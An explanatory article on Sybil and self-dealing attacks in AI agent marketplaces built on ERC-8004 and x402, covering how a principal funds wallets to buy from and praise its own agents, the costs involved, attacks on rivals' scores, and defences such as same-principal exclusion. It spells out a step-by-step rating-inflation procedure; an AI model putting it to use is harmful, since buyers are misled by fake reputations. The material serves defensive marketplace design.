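# Sybil and self-dealing resistance in agent marketplaces where one principal controls several agents

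## Agents, principals and reputation in agent marketplaces

An agent marketplace is an online market in which software agents find, hire, pay and rate one another on behalf of people or organisations. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that controls it and for whom it acts. Buyers usually know nothing about the sellers they meet, so the marketplace combines past customers' ratings into a reputation score that helps the next buyer choose. A principal with several agents can have one buy from another and rate it highly, so that the score includes the principal's opinion of its own service. Sybil resistance and self-dealing resistance are the rules and techniques that keep such ratings from misleading buyers.

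Most agents in these marketplaces run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines such an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step towards a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Other software turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a web request or signing a payment. The same report also sorts deployments by who governs them. One organisation may run every agent, several may share a platform under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. Marketplaces belong to the shared and open settings, and in the open setting nobody can make participants identify themselves.

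The idea that agents represent principals, "such as people and businesses", is older than language models. Yu and Singh (2002) used it in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* to explain why strangers need reputation. Passwords, keys and certificates establish at most that some other party issued a credential. Even a buyer who knows who the seller is has no reason to think the seller will act in the buyer's interest. A record of the seller's conduct helps, and a buyer who has never dealt with the seller must rely on the experience of others. eCampusOntario's *Attacks and Defences* describes a seller's reputation on eBay as a conglomeration of ratings from everyone the seller has dealt with. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, add that these systems aim to give an accurate assessment while preserving anonymity.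 These aims conflict, because the anonymity that protects an honest rater also hides when two raters answer to the same person.

### One purchase, from discovery to rating

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read and that can run small programs. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing what the agent offers. The Reputation Registry holds feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for instance by validators who rerun the job and forfeit a deposit if they cheat. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found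 no working copy of the Validation Registry on the three main networks they studied up to 13 May 2026. By then, the other two registries had recorded more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 items of feedback. Only 3 to 15 per cent of the agents, depending on the network, had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

Suppose now that a law firm's agent needs a Portuguese contract in English. It searches the Identity Registry, opens the description files of several translation agents and finds the web addresses at which they take orders. It then turns to the Reputation Registry, which computes no official score. The reader supplies a list of raters' addresses and, if it likes, a tag that says what the feedback should be about, and the registry returns the plain average

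S = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where v₁ to vₙ are the values that those raters gave and have not withdrawn. Whoever reads the registry therefore decides whose ratings count. The drafters meant it that way: in the text of the standard on Ethereum's own site they warned that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks and spam, and they expected other parties to build systems that judge the raters.

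ERC-8004 leaves payment out. The law firm's agent might pay through x402, an open protocol named after the long-reserved web status code 402, "Payment Required". According to Coinbase's *x402 Whitepaper*, the protocol lets software pay for a service in stablecoins (digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar) without a subscription or an access key. The exchange, as Coinbase's *x402* documentation lays it out, runs as follows:

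1. The buyer's agent sends an ordinary web request to the translation agent's server.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a list of acceptable ways to pay. A buyer that already knows the terms can skip these two steps.
3. The buyer's agent picks one, signs a payment and sends the request again with the payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment itself or passes it to a facilitator, a separate service that verifies and executes payments.
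5. If the payment is valid, the server does the work. It or the facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain.
6. The server returns the translation together with a record of the settlement.

Afterwards the law firm's agent can write its feedback to the Reputation Registry. The feedback consists of a number, up to two tags, and optionally a link to a file with more detail, which can include the x402 transaction as proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings from the rated agent's registered owner or operators and accepts them from any other address, typically for a few cents or less. The rater, meaning the identity that submits a rating, does not need to have bought anything, be registered, or be an agent. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that ordinary wallets supplied most of the feedback and that agents rarely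 rated other agents.

Every step of this purchase leaves a record linked to an address. The signature on the payment proves that somebody controls the paying wallet, but neither the translation agent nor any later reader of the rating can learn from it who controls the wallet or what else they own.

### Why one principal may run several agents

Many principals will have good reasons to run more than one agent. A language company may sell translation, proofreading and transcription through separate agents, so that each service earns its own record and a bad transcription does not harm the translation agent's reputation. The same company may need one agent to buy computing time and another to take orders, with different spending powers. Its engineers will want test copies that place trial orders before they release a new version to customers. De Rossi and colleagues' draft allowed one agent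 to act as client, seller and validator at once, "without restriction", but principals need not combine these roles, and separating them may be more secure.

Some large holdings in the registries have ordinary explanations. Xiong and colleagues traced 605 identities on the Base network to a contract of Olas, a project that had linked each of them to a distinct service. An account they associate with another platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. A platform can therefore register thousands of agents without operating them. Because the holder of a token may not be the agent's principal, and one principal can spread its agents over any number of addresses, the number of tokens at an address does not measure control or abuse.

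A purchase between two agents of one principal can be harmless. A company's translation agent may pay the same company's proofreading agent to check its drafts, much as one department bills another. The purchase becomes harmful when the proofreading agent receives a rating that other marketplace users mistake for an outside customer's.

### Sybil identities, self-dealing and collusion

The term "Sybil" in this sense comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which studied networks that store copies of a file on several remote machines in case one fails or cheats. The paper distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the label by which others on the network know it. A user who stores five copies under five identities may be storing them all on one machine, in which case the copies give no protection if that machine fails or cheats. Five ratings in an agent marketplace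 are similarly unreliable if one principal controls all the agents that gave them.

Douceur found that a network has almost no way to detect one party posing as several unless a central authority vouches for identities. Two entities can directly show a third that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest admissible participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, one machine can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers also fails, because if q vouchers are enough for admission, q attackers can admit any number of invented members. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks remain possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources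 and test one another simultaneously, which no large open system can arrange.

Douceur's model assumes that every honest entity presents exactly one identity, so a second one is counterfeit by definition. This assumption does not carry over to agent marketplaces, where an honest language company can have three agents, each with its own identity. In a marketplace, an identity is therefore a Sybil identity if it is one of several that look independent but are controlled by the same principal. If the company openly listed its three agents as its own, nobody would mistake one agent's praise of another for outside opinion.

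Two further terms describe conduct. Self-dealing is a purchase or rating in which the same principal controls both sides. Collusion is a set of coordinated ratings or trades meant to mislead others, whether or not the parties share a principal. The simplest case of self-dealing looks like this:

```
Principal P  -- controls -->  buyer agent A
Principal P  -- controls -->  seller agent B
A  -- pays and praises -->  B
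```

If A looks like an independent customer and P wants buyers to believe it, this is also collusion, and A and B are Sybil identities. If A is a test copy whose trial orders stay out of the score, it is self-dealing and nothing worse. Collusion can equally do without self-dealing:

```
Principal P  -- controls -->  seller agent A
Principal Q  -- controls -->  seller agent B
A  -- praises -->  B
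B  -- praises -->  A
```

P and Q are different people with one agent each, and neither uses a false identity, but a buyer who trusts their praise of each other is no better off than in the first diagram, where P controls more than one agent. The security literature often does not distinguish the two cases. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who collude to file false ratings and adds in brackets that they may be "distinct or sybils". The distinction hardly matters to the buyer, but it determines which remedy can work for a marketplace, because a perfect record of who controls which agent would expose P in the first diagram and show nothing wrong between P and Q.

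A principal can use extra identities for different purposes. The most obvious is to praise itself, which ENISA lists as ballot stuffing and Xiong and colleagues call inflation. Another is to disparage rivals (bad-mouthing, or suppression). This is not self-dealing, because the rater and the rated agent have different principals, but several complaints that seem to come from separate customers all come from one competitor.

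A principal can also abandon an agent with a bad record and continue under a new name. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) gives the terms "change of identities" and "whitewashing" for this practice. The principal uses the identities one after another and needs no false ratings. In Yu and Singh's model, a buyer trusts a seller if the belief that the seller is trustworthy, minus the belief that it is not, reaches a threshold. A newcomer has no evidence on either side and scores zero, while a seller with a bad record scores below zero. If the threshold is zero, a cheat can regain buyers' trust with a new identity. Any higher threshold shuts out the cheat, but also every honest newcomer who has no one to vouch for them.

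### When a rating is evidence

In Yu and Singh's model, each witness divides one unit of belief about a seller between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". Suppose one witness puts 0.8 on trustworthy and 0.2 on undecided, and a second puts 0.9 on trustworthy and 0.1 on undecided. Because neither puts any belief on untrustworthy, the rule for combining them multiplies the undecided parts, giving 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The combined belief that the seller is trustworthy is then 0.98, higher than either witness's own figure.

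That rise is legitimate only if the testimonies draw on distinct bodies of evidence, as the rule requires. If one principal controls both witnesses, the second may be repeating the first. If that principal also controls the seller, the 0.98 reflects only the principal's promotion of its own seller. Adding more raters under the same control raises the number further. Three who each claim 0.8 leave only 0.2³ = 0.008 undecided, so the buyer arrives at 0.992 without having learned anything about the translations.

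A rating is therefore evidence only to the extent that the rater's interests are independent of the seller's. They are most obviously not independent when the two share a principal, but P and Q showed that this can happen without a shared principal. The marketplace records identities, payments and scores, but not interests. Its operator can try to find out who is behind each identity, or look for a scoring method that stays reliable without that information.

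## How one principal inflates its agents' ratings

Suppose the law firm's agent considers only translation agents whose ratings average at least 90 out of 100, and a principal, P, owns one with an average of 80. P can improve the agent's translations and wait for better ratings, or it can create fake customers within minutes and have them give the agent high ratings.

### The attack, step by step

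1. P creates several wallets to act as raters. A wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys that software generates instantly and for free, and its owner does not have to register it anywhere.
2. P sends each wallet some money: a little of the network's own currency to pay the fee for submitting a rating, and enough stablecoin to buy a translation.
3. Each wallet orders a translation from P's agent and pays for it through x402.
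4. P moves the agent's takings back to its own account and uses them to fund the next wallets.
5. Each wallet rates the agent 100. It can attach the x402 transaction as proof of payment, and the proof will be genuine.
6. P abandons the wallets, or keeps them to promote another agent.

ERC-8004's ban on self-rating does not prevent this sequence because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, P can evade the ban with a newly funded wallet. P needs steps 3 and 4 only in marketplaces that, unlike ERC-8004, require a receipt or rank sellers by sales. Even there, P's agent doesn't have to translate anything, because these customers won't complain.

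Xiong and colleagues found groups of raters that behaved much like P's wallets on each of the three networks they studied, and linked them by tracing who had first funded them. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. On Ethereum, nine linked wallets wrote 90 ratings for three agents, and almost nine in ten were 100. These records are better evidence of coordination than of self-dealing, because they do not show whether the person who funded the raters also owned the agents they rated. A promoter hired by the owners would produce the same records.

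### The cost of paying oneself

The purchases in step 3 look like the expensive part of the attack, but P gets the price back. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, a study of reputation in agent marketplaces by researchers at the stablecoin company Circle, put this into a simple rule. If a wallet of P's pays an amount w, and the network charges a fee f, then

cost to P = f, if P also controls the seller

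cost to P = w + f, if the seller is independent

Suppose P's wallets make 100 purchases at $5 each, so that the agent appears to have earned $500. Ramji and colleagues use an average transaction fee of 1.7 cents for the networks that settle x402 payments. At that rate, the purchases cost P $1.70, and passing the money to the next wallet after each purchase costs another $1.70. P can reuse the same $5 for every purchase, so it needs little capital beyond that.

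If the marketplace takes a commission, P pays that too. Traders on cryptocurrency exchanges have similarly long bought from themselves to make a token look popular, a practice called wash trading. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, a 2021 analysis of the exchanges IDEX and EtherDelta, found wash trades worth $159 million. Both exchanges charged 0.3 per cent, so the traders paid about $478,000 in commission on these trades.

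On x402 the cost can be lower still, because the facilitator usually pays the network fee. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. In the largest group of linked wallets that they describe, one funder sent 337 wallets identical sums of $50 or $40 in stablecoin. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments, averaging just over a cent, to a single address. That address received $415,765 and sent $408,848, or 98.34 per cent, back to the funder. The difference of $6,917 is about 0.02 cents per payment.

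Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operator's intentions, and they allow that payments within a group like this may record real work done elsewhere. A company that holds wallets for its customers would also fund many of them from one account. But they regard the return of the money as a separate and deliberate step, because a seller in an ordinary x402 sale has no reason to send its takings to whoever funded the buyer. The group's 31.6 million payments cost their sender less than $7,000. The facilitators paid the network fees, which came to roughly $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments on the study's central estimate, or about a quarter of a cent each.

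### Moving an average

How many ratings P needs depends on how the marketplace combines them. ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, which returns a plain mean, accepts almost any number as a rating, up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If P's agent has n ratings with mean m, and P adds one rating of value x, the new mean is (nm + x) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to a target T and solving for x gives

x = (n + 1)T − nm

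P's agent has 20 ratings with a mean of 80, and P wants to raise the mean to 90. By the formula, P can do this with one rating of 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. Additional honest ratings do not protect the score, because P can enter a larger number. Xiong and colleagues calculate that an agent would need at least 10³⁶ ratings before the required rating exceeded the registry's limit. A rating of 290 might not look strange either, because they found 764 values above 100 on Base, almost all of them sales figures that users had recorded in the same field under a revenue tag. A careful reader can average only the ratings under one tag, but P can put that tag on its own rating.

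A marketplace can block the single huge rating by capping ratings at some maximum V. P must then submit several top ratings. With k of them the mean becomes (nm + kV) / (n + k), which reaches T when

k = n(T − m) / (V − T), rounded up to a whole number

For P's agent and a cap of 100, that is 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 invented customers, as many as the agent has had real ones. If the agent had only three ratings with the same mean of 80, P would need three invented customers, and a seller with no ratings needs one. The number also rises sharply as the target T approaches the cap V, because the divisor shrinks and each top rating raises the mean by less.

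The median is the middle value when all ratings are sorted, or halfway between the two middle values when there is an even number of ratings. It resists extreme values far better than the mean does. Adding a rating of 290 to twenty ratings of 80 leaves the median at 80. An attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control the median completely. When ratings are capped, however, controlling the median can be easier than moving the mean. The table gives the number of top ratings P needs when every honest rating is 80 and the cap is 100.

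| Honest ratings | Target | Top ratings needed: mean | Top ratings needed: median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 95 | 60 | 21 |
| 20 | 99 | 380 | 21 |
| 3 | 90 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 95 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 99 | 57 | 4 |

Once P has supplied more than half the ratings, the median jumps to 100, while the honest 80s still hold the mean below that. The median protects better when the agent's score is already near its target. Raising the score of an agent with twenty ratings of 88 to 90 takes four ratings of 100 under a mean and twenty under a median. Neither rule gives much protection when a seller has only three ratings, and both assume that the buyer counts ratings from P's wallets at all.

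### The price of a rating on ERC-8004

Most rated agents on ERC-8004 are close to the three-rating case. Xiong and colleagues found that by May 2026, rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings each on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. They applied the capped formula to ratings that appeared to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each network, one additional rating of 100 raised the median agent to 90. Between 68 and 88 per cent of agents, depending on the network, needed no more than five such ratings to reach 90, and over 60 per cent needed no more than five to reach 95.

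The median fee for submitting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needs only one rating to reach 90, so these fees are also the median cost of raising an agent to that score. They exclude the cost of any purchase and of funding a new wallet, which takes at least one more transaction. Using ten separate raters on Base still costs an attacker only cents.

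To judge whether such an attack could be profitable, Xiong and colleagues compared its cost with the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. The median was about $0.70 per agent, or 259 times the cost of the rating, and the mean was $16.74. These figures cover only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could confidently assign to them. Those agents may have received more, because the count omits payments into shared wallets or through an escrow service. The attacker's profit would depend on the extra orders that a better score brings in, and the study did not measure whether buyers followed the scores or lost money by doing so. A principal also might not bother to cheat for $0.70.

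A principal can gain more from inflated ratings if buyers let the score decide how much to spend. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) considers a buyer's agent that turns a seller's reputation directly into a payment decision. The registry does not limit how much that agent can lose, and the price of a rating does not rise with the size of the order, so a rating that cost a quarter of a cent could precede an advance payment of $10,000.

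If buyers ignored ratings that come without evidence of a purchase, they would have almost no ratings left on ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues searched the files linked to each rating for a reference to a payment or a task. They found neither in 98.7 per cent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 per cent on Base and 100 per cent, after rounding, on BNB Smart Chain. Because raters might have paid without recording it there, the researchers also checked whether each rater on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2 per cent of raters had, and they gave 5.1 per cent of the ratings.

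The few ratings that do cite a payment are no more reliable. The registry does not check the citation, so a rater can enter anything. On Base, 92.6 per cent of the ratings that cited a payment came from raters whom Xiong and colleagues had flagged as probably coordinated, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Checking each citation against the blockchain would expose invented payments and payments to other sellers, but it would not expose P, because P's wallets did pay P's agent.

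### Counts of buyers, payments and volume

Some marketplaces and directories rank sellers by what customers do, ignoring ratings and reviews. For example, x402scan, a public index of x402 services, ranks them by completed transactions. P inflates such a ranking by following steps 1 to 4 of the same attack and skipping the rating.

Ramji and colleagues added an imaginary new seller to a data set of 24.4 million x402 payments from a 90-day period. They computed what its owner would have to spend to raise it in the lists of sellers recommended to buyers, which held 381 candidates on average. Under a simple usage ranking, a place in the top 25 cost $310 and a place in the top ten $848. First place cost $217,539, because it required 12.8 million fees. The researchers define this ranking as a count of distinct buyers, but the data set contained only 136,646 buyers, so the prices must be for a ranking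 that counts payments.

Ranking sellers by a true count of distinct buyers would make the top position much cheaper to take, even though the measure sounds stricter. At 1.7 cents for each new wallet and its payment, P could spend about $2,300 to outrank a seller who had been paid by all 136,646 of those buyers. P would only need more wallets than the seller has buyers, and wouldn't have to match the millions of payments made by the most active customer.

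Volume is cheaper again, because one large payment counts for as much as many small ones. Ramji and colleagues tested a ranking that adds up what a seller received from customers who share another seller with the buyer. P makes one tiny payment to a seller the buyer already uses, which qualifies its wallet as such a customer, and then one large payment to itself. The fees came to about two cents. That figure leaves out the cost of having the large sum available for a moment, though P can avoid even this by sending a smaller sum around repeatedly. (A ranking can instead follow the paths that payments take from a buyer's own past purchases, which makes the false payments more expensive.)

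Inflated counts are common. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base and found that 21.2 per cent either went from a wallet to itself or circulated in a group that no money ever left. Another 63.8 per cent moved between wallets in the same linked group, though they could not rule out that a real business was behind these payments. The remaining 15 per cent went to someone outside any group they had found. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

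The count began its largest sustained decline of the period when the dominant facilitator started charging a fee for each payment on 1 January 2026. Several of the largest groups of wallets also shut down that month, so Ling and colleagues do not attribute the whole decline to the fee.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found a similar pattern with simpler tests. Hodge started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on Base, Solana and Polygon, then removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and all sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers. About half the money remained. The last test shows how hard it is to correct a count using only the count itself, because it removes an honest new seller with nine customers, while P can pass it by creating a tenth wallet.

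### Turning the method on a rival

P can also use its wallets to give low ratings to a competing translation agent. The formula for a single unbounded rating still applies, with a target below the current mean. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero.

Capping the scale at both ends, say at 0 and 100, rules this out but leaves a striking imbalance. To push a rival from mean m down to T, P needs

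k = n(m − T) / T, rounded up

ratings of zero. If the rival has 20 ratings with a mean of 95, two zeros bring it below 90, where the law firm's agent no longer considers it. Lifting P's own agent from 80 to 90 took twenty ratings. Good scores lie close to the top of the scale, so a false zero sits much further from the mean than a false 100 and moves it much more. Even the agent with 1,552 ratings would fall to just under 90 after 171 zeros, which at the median fee on Base cost 46 cents. A median is much harder to pull down in this way, because P would again have to supply about half of the records.

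Coordinated wallets can lower agents' scores without meaning to attack them. On BNB Smart Chain, removing the ratings that Xiong and colleagues flagged would raise the scores of agents with other ratings by a median of 9.1 points. The largest group the researchers describe there wrote 21,863 ratings for 312 agents, and 73 per cent of those ratings were exactly 70. A script that gave every agent the same middling mark explains this pattern better than an attempt to harm a competitor.

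If a marketplace requires a verified purchase before each rating, it costs P more to downrate a rival than to praise its own agent. P's wallets must buy from the rival at full price, and P does not get that money back. At $5 a translation, the two zero ratings cost $10 plus fees. When P rates its own agent, it loses only the fees because the purchase price returns to it. The requirement therefore deters attacks on competitors but does little to prevent self-praise.

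### What language models change

The rating inflation described so far doesn't require artificial intelligence, since a short script can create wallets, send payments and submit ratings of 100. Written reviews used to take more work because somebody had to compose them, and people who write many reviews for money tend to repeat themselves. A language model can produce hundreds of reviews at little cost, each with different vocabulary and a different small complaint. One might describe a rental contract from Porto that came back within the hour, and another a patent application in which the agent asked about two ambiguous terms.

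The model can also supply the transactions behind the reviews. P's buyer agents can draft different contracts, order translations of them at irregular intervals and comment accurately on the results. A reader who checks a review against the order will find a match, because the order took place and the agent did the work. The review is still misleading because it implies that an independent customer chose to place the order.

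Fluent reviews help P when the law firm's agent opens the linked files and weighs what customers wrote, or when a marketplace searches for duplicate wording to catch false raters. They don't affect the average that ERC-8004 returns, which uses only the numbers. Rating campaigns on ERC-8004 have been crude, repeating the same scores and tags.

In a shop meant for people, a customer who buys around the clock, always for the same small sum, is probably a program. Agent marketplaces also make this clue useless for spotting fake customers. Ling and colleagues observe that genuine customers on x402 are programs too, and that an agent paying a fixed price of $0.001 per request will legitimately send thousands of identical payments. P's wallets therefore only have to resemble other software to pass as genuine customers.

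## Leaving out ratings between agents of the same principal

P's wallets pass for genuine customers only while nobody connects them with P. Once a marketplace connects them, it no longer has to judge whether their reviews sound plausible or their purchases took place. It can apply same-principal exclusion, which leaves out of the score every rating whose rater and rated agent share a principal. This requires a principal map, a record that assigns each agent or address to the principal believed to control it. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that ordinary wallets give most of the ratings on ERC-8004, so the map has to cover plain addresses as well as registered agents. Suppose for now that the marketplace has such a map, possibly with gaps.

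### The calculation

Each rating i of a seller s has a rater rᵢ and a value vᵢ. Let π(x) be the principal that the map assigns to x, and let c be the largest number of votes that one principal may have. The marketplace computes the score in four steps:

1. Drop every rating i for which π(rᵢ) = π(s).
2. Group the remaining ratings by the rater's principal. Principal q then has n_q ratings with an average of a_q.
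3. Give each principal the weight w_q = min(n_q, c).
4. Compute S = Σ w_q a_q / Σ w_q, where both sums run over the remaining principals.

The marketplace uses the map to remove ratings from the seller's own principal, counts each other customer's ratings up to a cap if there is one, and averages again. Without a cap, the score is the plain mean of the ratings left after step 1. With c = 1, each customer has one vote, equal to the average of all the ratings it gave. If no ratings remain, the marketplace should show that the seller has no score, because a zero would rank an unrated seller level with the worst one.

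The marketplace also has to decide how to treat addresses missing from the map. It can treat each one as a separate principal, which gives a vote to every wallet P has kept unlinked. Or it can ignore them all, which discards ratings from honest customers who never identified themselves. On a registry that accepts ratings from any new wallet, ignoring unknown addresses would exclude nearly all raters, so the examples below treat each one as a separate principal.

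### What a missed link costs

P also owns a transcription agent. Four independent customers have each rated it 60, and eight wallets that P controls have each rated it 100. The score depends on how much the map contains:

- With no exclusion, it is (4 × 60 + 8 × 100) / 12 = 86.7.
- With all eight wallets linked to P, it is (4 × 60) / 4 = 60.
- With two of the eight links missed, it is (4 × 60 + 2 × 100) / 6 = 73.3.
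- If the map shows that those two wallets share a principal, but not that the principal is P, and c = 1, it is (4 × 60 + 1 × 100) / 5 = 68.

P's wallets added 26.7 points to the honest score. A map that misses a quarter of them leaves half of that inflation, 13.3 points. The first missed wallet adds 8 points, the second 5.3 and the third 3.8, so a map that catches most of P's wallets may remove much less of the inflation than its success rate suggests. Missed wallets distort a score less when the seller has many independent ratings. If forty customers had rated the agent 60, two missed wallets would raise its score only to 61.9.

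The cap helps because a marketplace can often tell that two wallets have the same owner without learning who the owner is. It limits P's gain to 8 points no matter how many wallets P adds to that linked group. P can still gain more by creating several groups that nobody has linked to each other, since each group gets its own vote.

A false link, which wrongly assigns an independent customer to the seller's principal, causes the opposite error by removing a genuine rating. If a seller has ratings of 90, 90 and 30, its average is 70. Wrongly linking one of the satisfied customers to the seller lowers the score to 60, while wrongly linking the dissatisfied customer raises it to 90. A seller could profit from making its critics' wallets look like its own, for instance by sending them money. A marketplace can guard against this by dropping only favourable ratings when the evidence for a link is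 weak, although honest sellers with false links would then lose favourable ratings and keep all their unfavourable ones.

### How far to extend the exclusion

Rules differ in which addresses they treat as the seller's. Suppose P sent one of its eight ratings from the address that owns the agent and one from an approved operator, an address that may manage the agent for its owner. Four came from wallets that the owner's address had funded, and two from wallets that another account had funded. Suppose also that the marketplace accepts every rating it does not exclude. Each row of the table adds one restriction.

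| Ratings the marketplace leaves out | P's ratings that still count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 86.7 |
| Those from the owner's address | 7 | 85.5 |
| Also those from approved operators | 6 | 84.0 |
| Also those from wallets the owner funded | 2 | 73.3 |
| The same, with one vote per funding group | 2, sharing one vote | 68.0 |
| All of P's | 0 | 60.0 |

Excluding the owner's address stops only principals who praise their agent from the account they used to register it. Excluding operators as well catches staff and software that the owner has openly given control. Neither step does much against a principal who intends to deceive, because both lists contain only addresses that the owner chose to disclose. The large drop in the table comes from excluding the funding group, or cluster, which is a set of wallets whose money traces back to a common source. This catches wallets that P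 created to rate its own agents and never declared.

One vote per principal also limits attacks on competitors, which same-principal exclusion does not affect. Two zeros from P lowered the average of a rival with twenty ratings from 95 to below 90. If P's wallets share a single vote, the rival's average falls only to 90.5. However, a law firm with two hundred orders then has no more influence than one with a single order. A higher cap restores some of the information from repeat orders but also gives P's unidentified wallets more influence. With c = 2, the transcription agent's score returns to 73.3.

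Some services limit ratings per address instead of per principal. This stops a single wallet from rating the same agent again and again. Xiong and colleagues found a wallet on Base that had rated one agent 1,181 times. But P can get around the limit by using more wallets. Limiting each principal to one vote would address this, and it need not reveal who the principal is. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes credentials with a nullifier, a one-time code that reveals a second use of the same credential without identifying its holder.

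If the marketplace also displays sales, it has to exclude those between agents of the same principal too. Otherwise, P's agent loses its false ratings but still appears with five hundred completed orders. To count buyers, the marketplace counts distinct principals other than the seller's own. The 337 linked wallets that Ling and colleagues described, with their 31.6 million payments, would then count as one buyer, or as none if the recipient turned out to have the same principal. Volume is harder to cap, because one legitimate customer may account for most of a new seller's income. The marketplace can exclude payments between agents of the same principal and show how much of the rest came from the largest customer. It should also not mark a rating as a verified purchase when buyer and seller share a principal, even if the receipt is genuine.

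### ERC-8004's ban on self-rating

ERC-8004 applies a narrow form of this exclusion by banning ratings from an agent's owner or approved operators. The Reputation Registry enforces the ban by looking up the rated agent in the Identity Registry. De Rossi and colleagues added this rule after their first draft. In that draft, every rater had to register as an agent, and a seller that accepted a task authorised the buyer to rate it afterwards.

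An older text of the standard on Ethereum's site let unregistered addresses leave ratings but still required the seller's permission. The seller's agent gave it by signing a message, called `feedbackAuth`, that named the customer, an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings. This kept out wallets that had never dealt with the seller, including a rival's. But P's agent could still sign for P's own wallets and allow each of them many ratings. The same text says that pre-authorisation "only partially mitigates spam" and that Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents.

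Requiring the seller's permission also has the drawback of giving the seller a say in who may criticise it. De Rossi and colleagues explained in the online discussion of the draft that they made the permission irrevocable because a seller would otherwise want to withdraw it after every bad rating. But a seller could still refuse to sign it.

The January 2026 version dropped the requirement for the seller's permission. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, a working implementation of that version, has no field for the permission in the function that submits a rating. According to *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, documentation by the blockchain services company Quicknode last updated in May 2026, the registry also requires no deposit and sets no minimum wallet age. Dissatisfied customers and competitors who have never placed an order can therefore both submit bad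 ratings without the seller's permission.

An owner can get around the ban with a new wallet, because the contract checks only whether the rater's address is listed as the agent's owner or one of its operators. A Quicknode tutorial (2026) lists the error message that developers see when they try to rate their own agent, along with a suggested fix, which is to connect a different wallet. The advice is presumably meant for honest developers testing their code, but the same step is enough to bypass the ban.

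The ban does not even cover every address that the registry itself ties to the agent. An agent can have a payment wallet that differs from its owner's address, and the registry accepts that wallet only with a signature that proves control of it. The ban does not cover this wallet, so it can be used to rate the agent it collects money for. Similarly, if one address owns a translation agent and a proofreading agent, either can rate the other from a separate payment wallet. These links are public, so a marketplace can identify and drop such ratings by reading the registry.

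Xiong and colleagues propose that the protocol limit influence per principal instead of per address, and supply a standard filter that groups raters by a common funder or by an identity that somebody has vouched for. The filter would extend the ban on self-rating from the owner's address to the owner's whole funding cluster, and cap what any other cluster can contribute. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested it. A contract cannot search past transactions, so an outside service would have to supply the clusters, and the protocol's users would have to trust its judgement.

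Their data suggest how many scores such a filter might affect. They removed every rating from a rater who shared a first funder with other raters, which was 41.4 per cent of ratings on Ethereum and more than 90 per cent on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. This left 15.8 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 per cent on Base with no ratings. Among the agents on Ethereum that lost only some of their ratings, the median score fell by 11 points.

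This test was broader than the proposal because it flagged raters whether or not their funder had any link to the seller. It was also harsher because it deleted whole clusters, where a cap would have left each cluster one vote. A common funder can be an exchange or a wallet provider that serves thousands of strangers, and deletion discards the ratings of all those customers. A cap also leaves them too little influence, but it does leave them some. If the funder is P, the cap leaves P a vote, unless the map also connects the cluster with P's agent.

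### When an agent changes hands

An agent on ERC-8004 is a transferable token, so its principal can change between one rating and the next. If the marketplace checks only the current map, a sale can bring excluded ratings back. Suppose P sells the transcription agent to Q. The map now assigns the agent to Q and the eight wallets to P, so the wallets' ratings count again and the score rises from 60 to 86.7. P could get the same result without a buyer by transferring the agent to an address that nobody has linked to P.

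The map therefore needs dates. If π_t(x) is the principal that controlled x at time t, step 1 should drop a rating made at time t when π_t(r) = π_t(s). P's praise for its own agent then stays excluded after the sale. An honest rating from a customer who bought the agent a year later still counts, because the two sides had different principals when it was made. Someone who has already agreed to buy the agent is not an ordinary customer, so a marketplace might also exclude ratings made shortly before a transfer.

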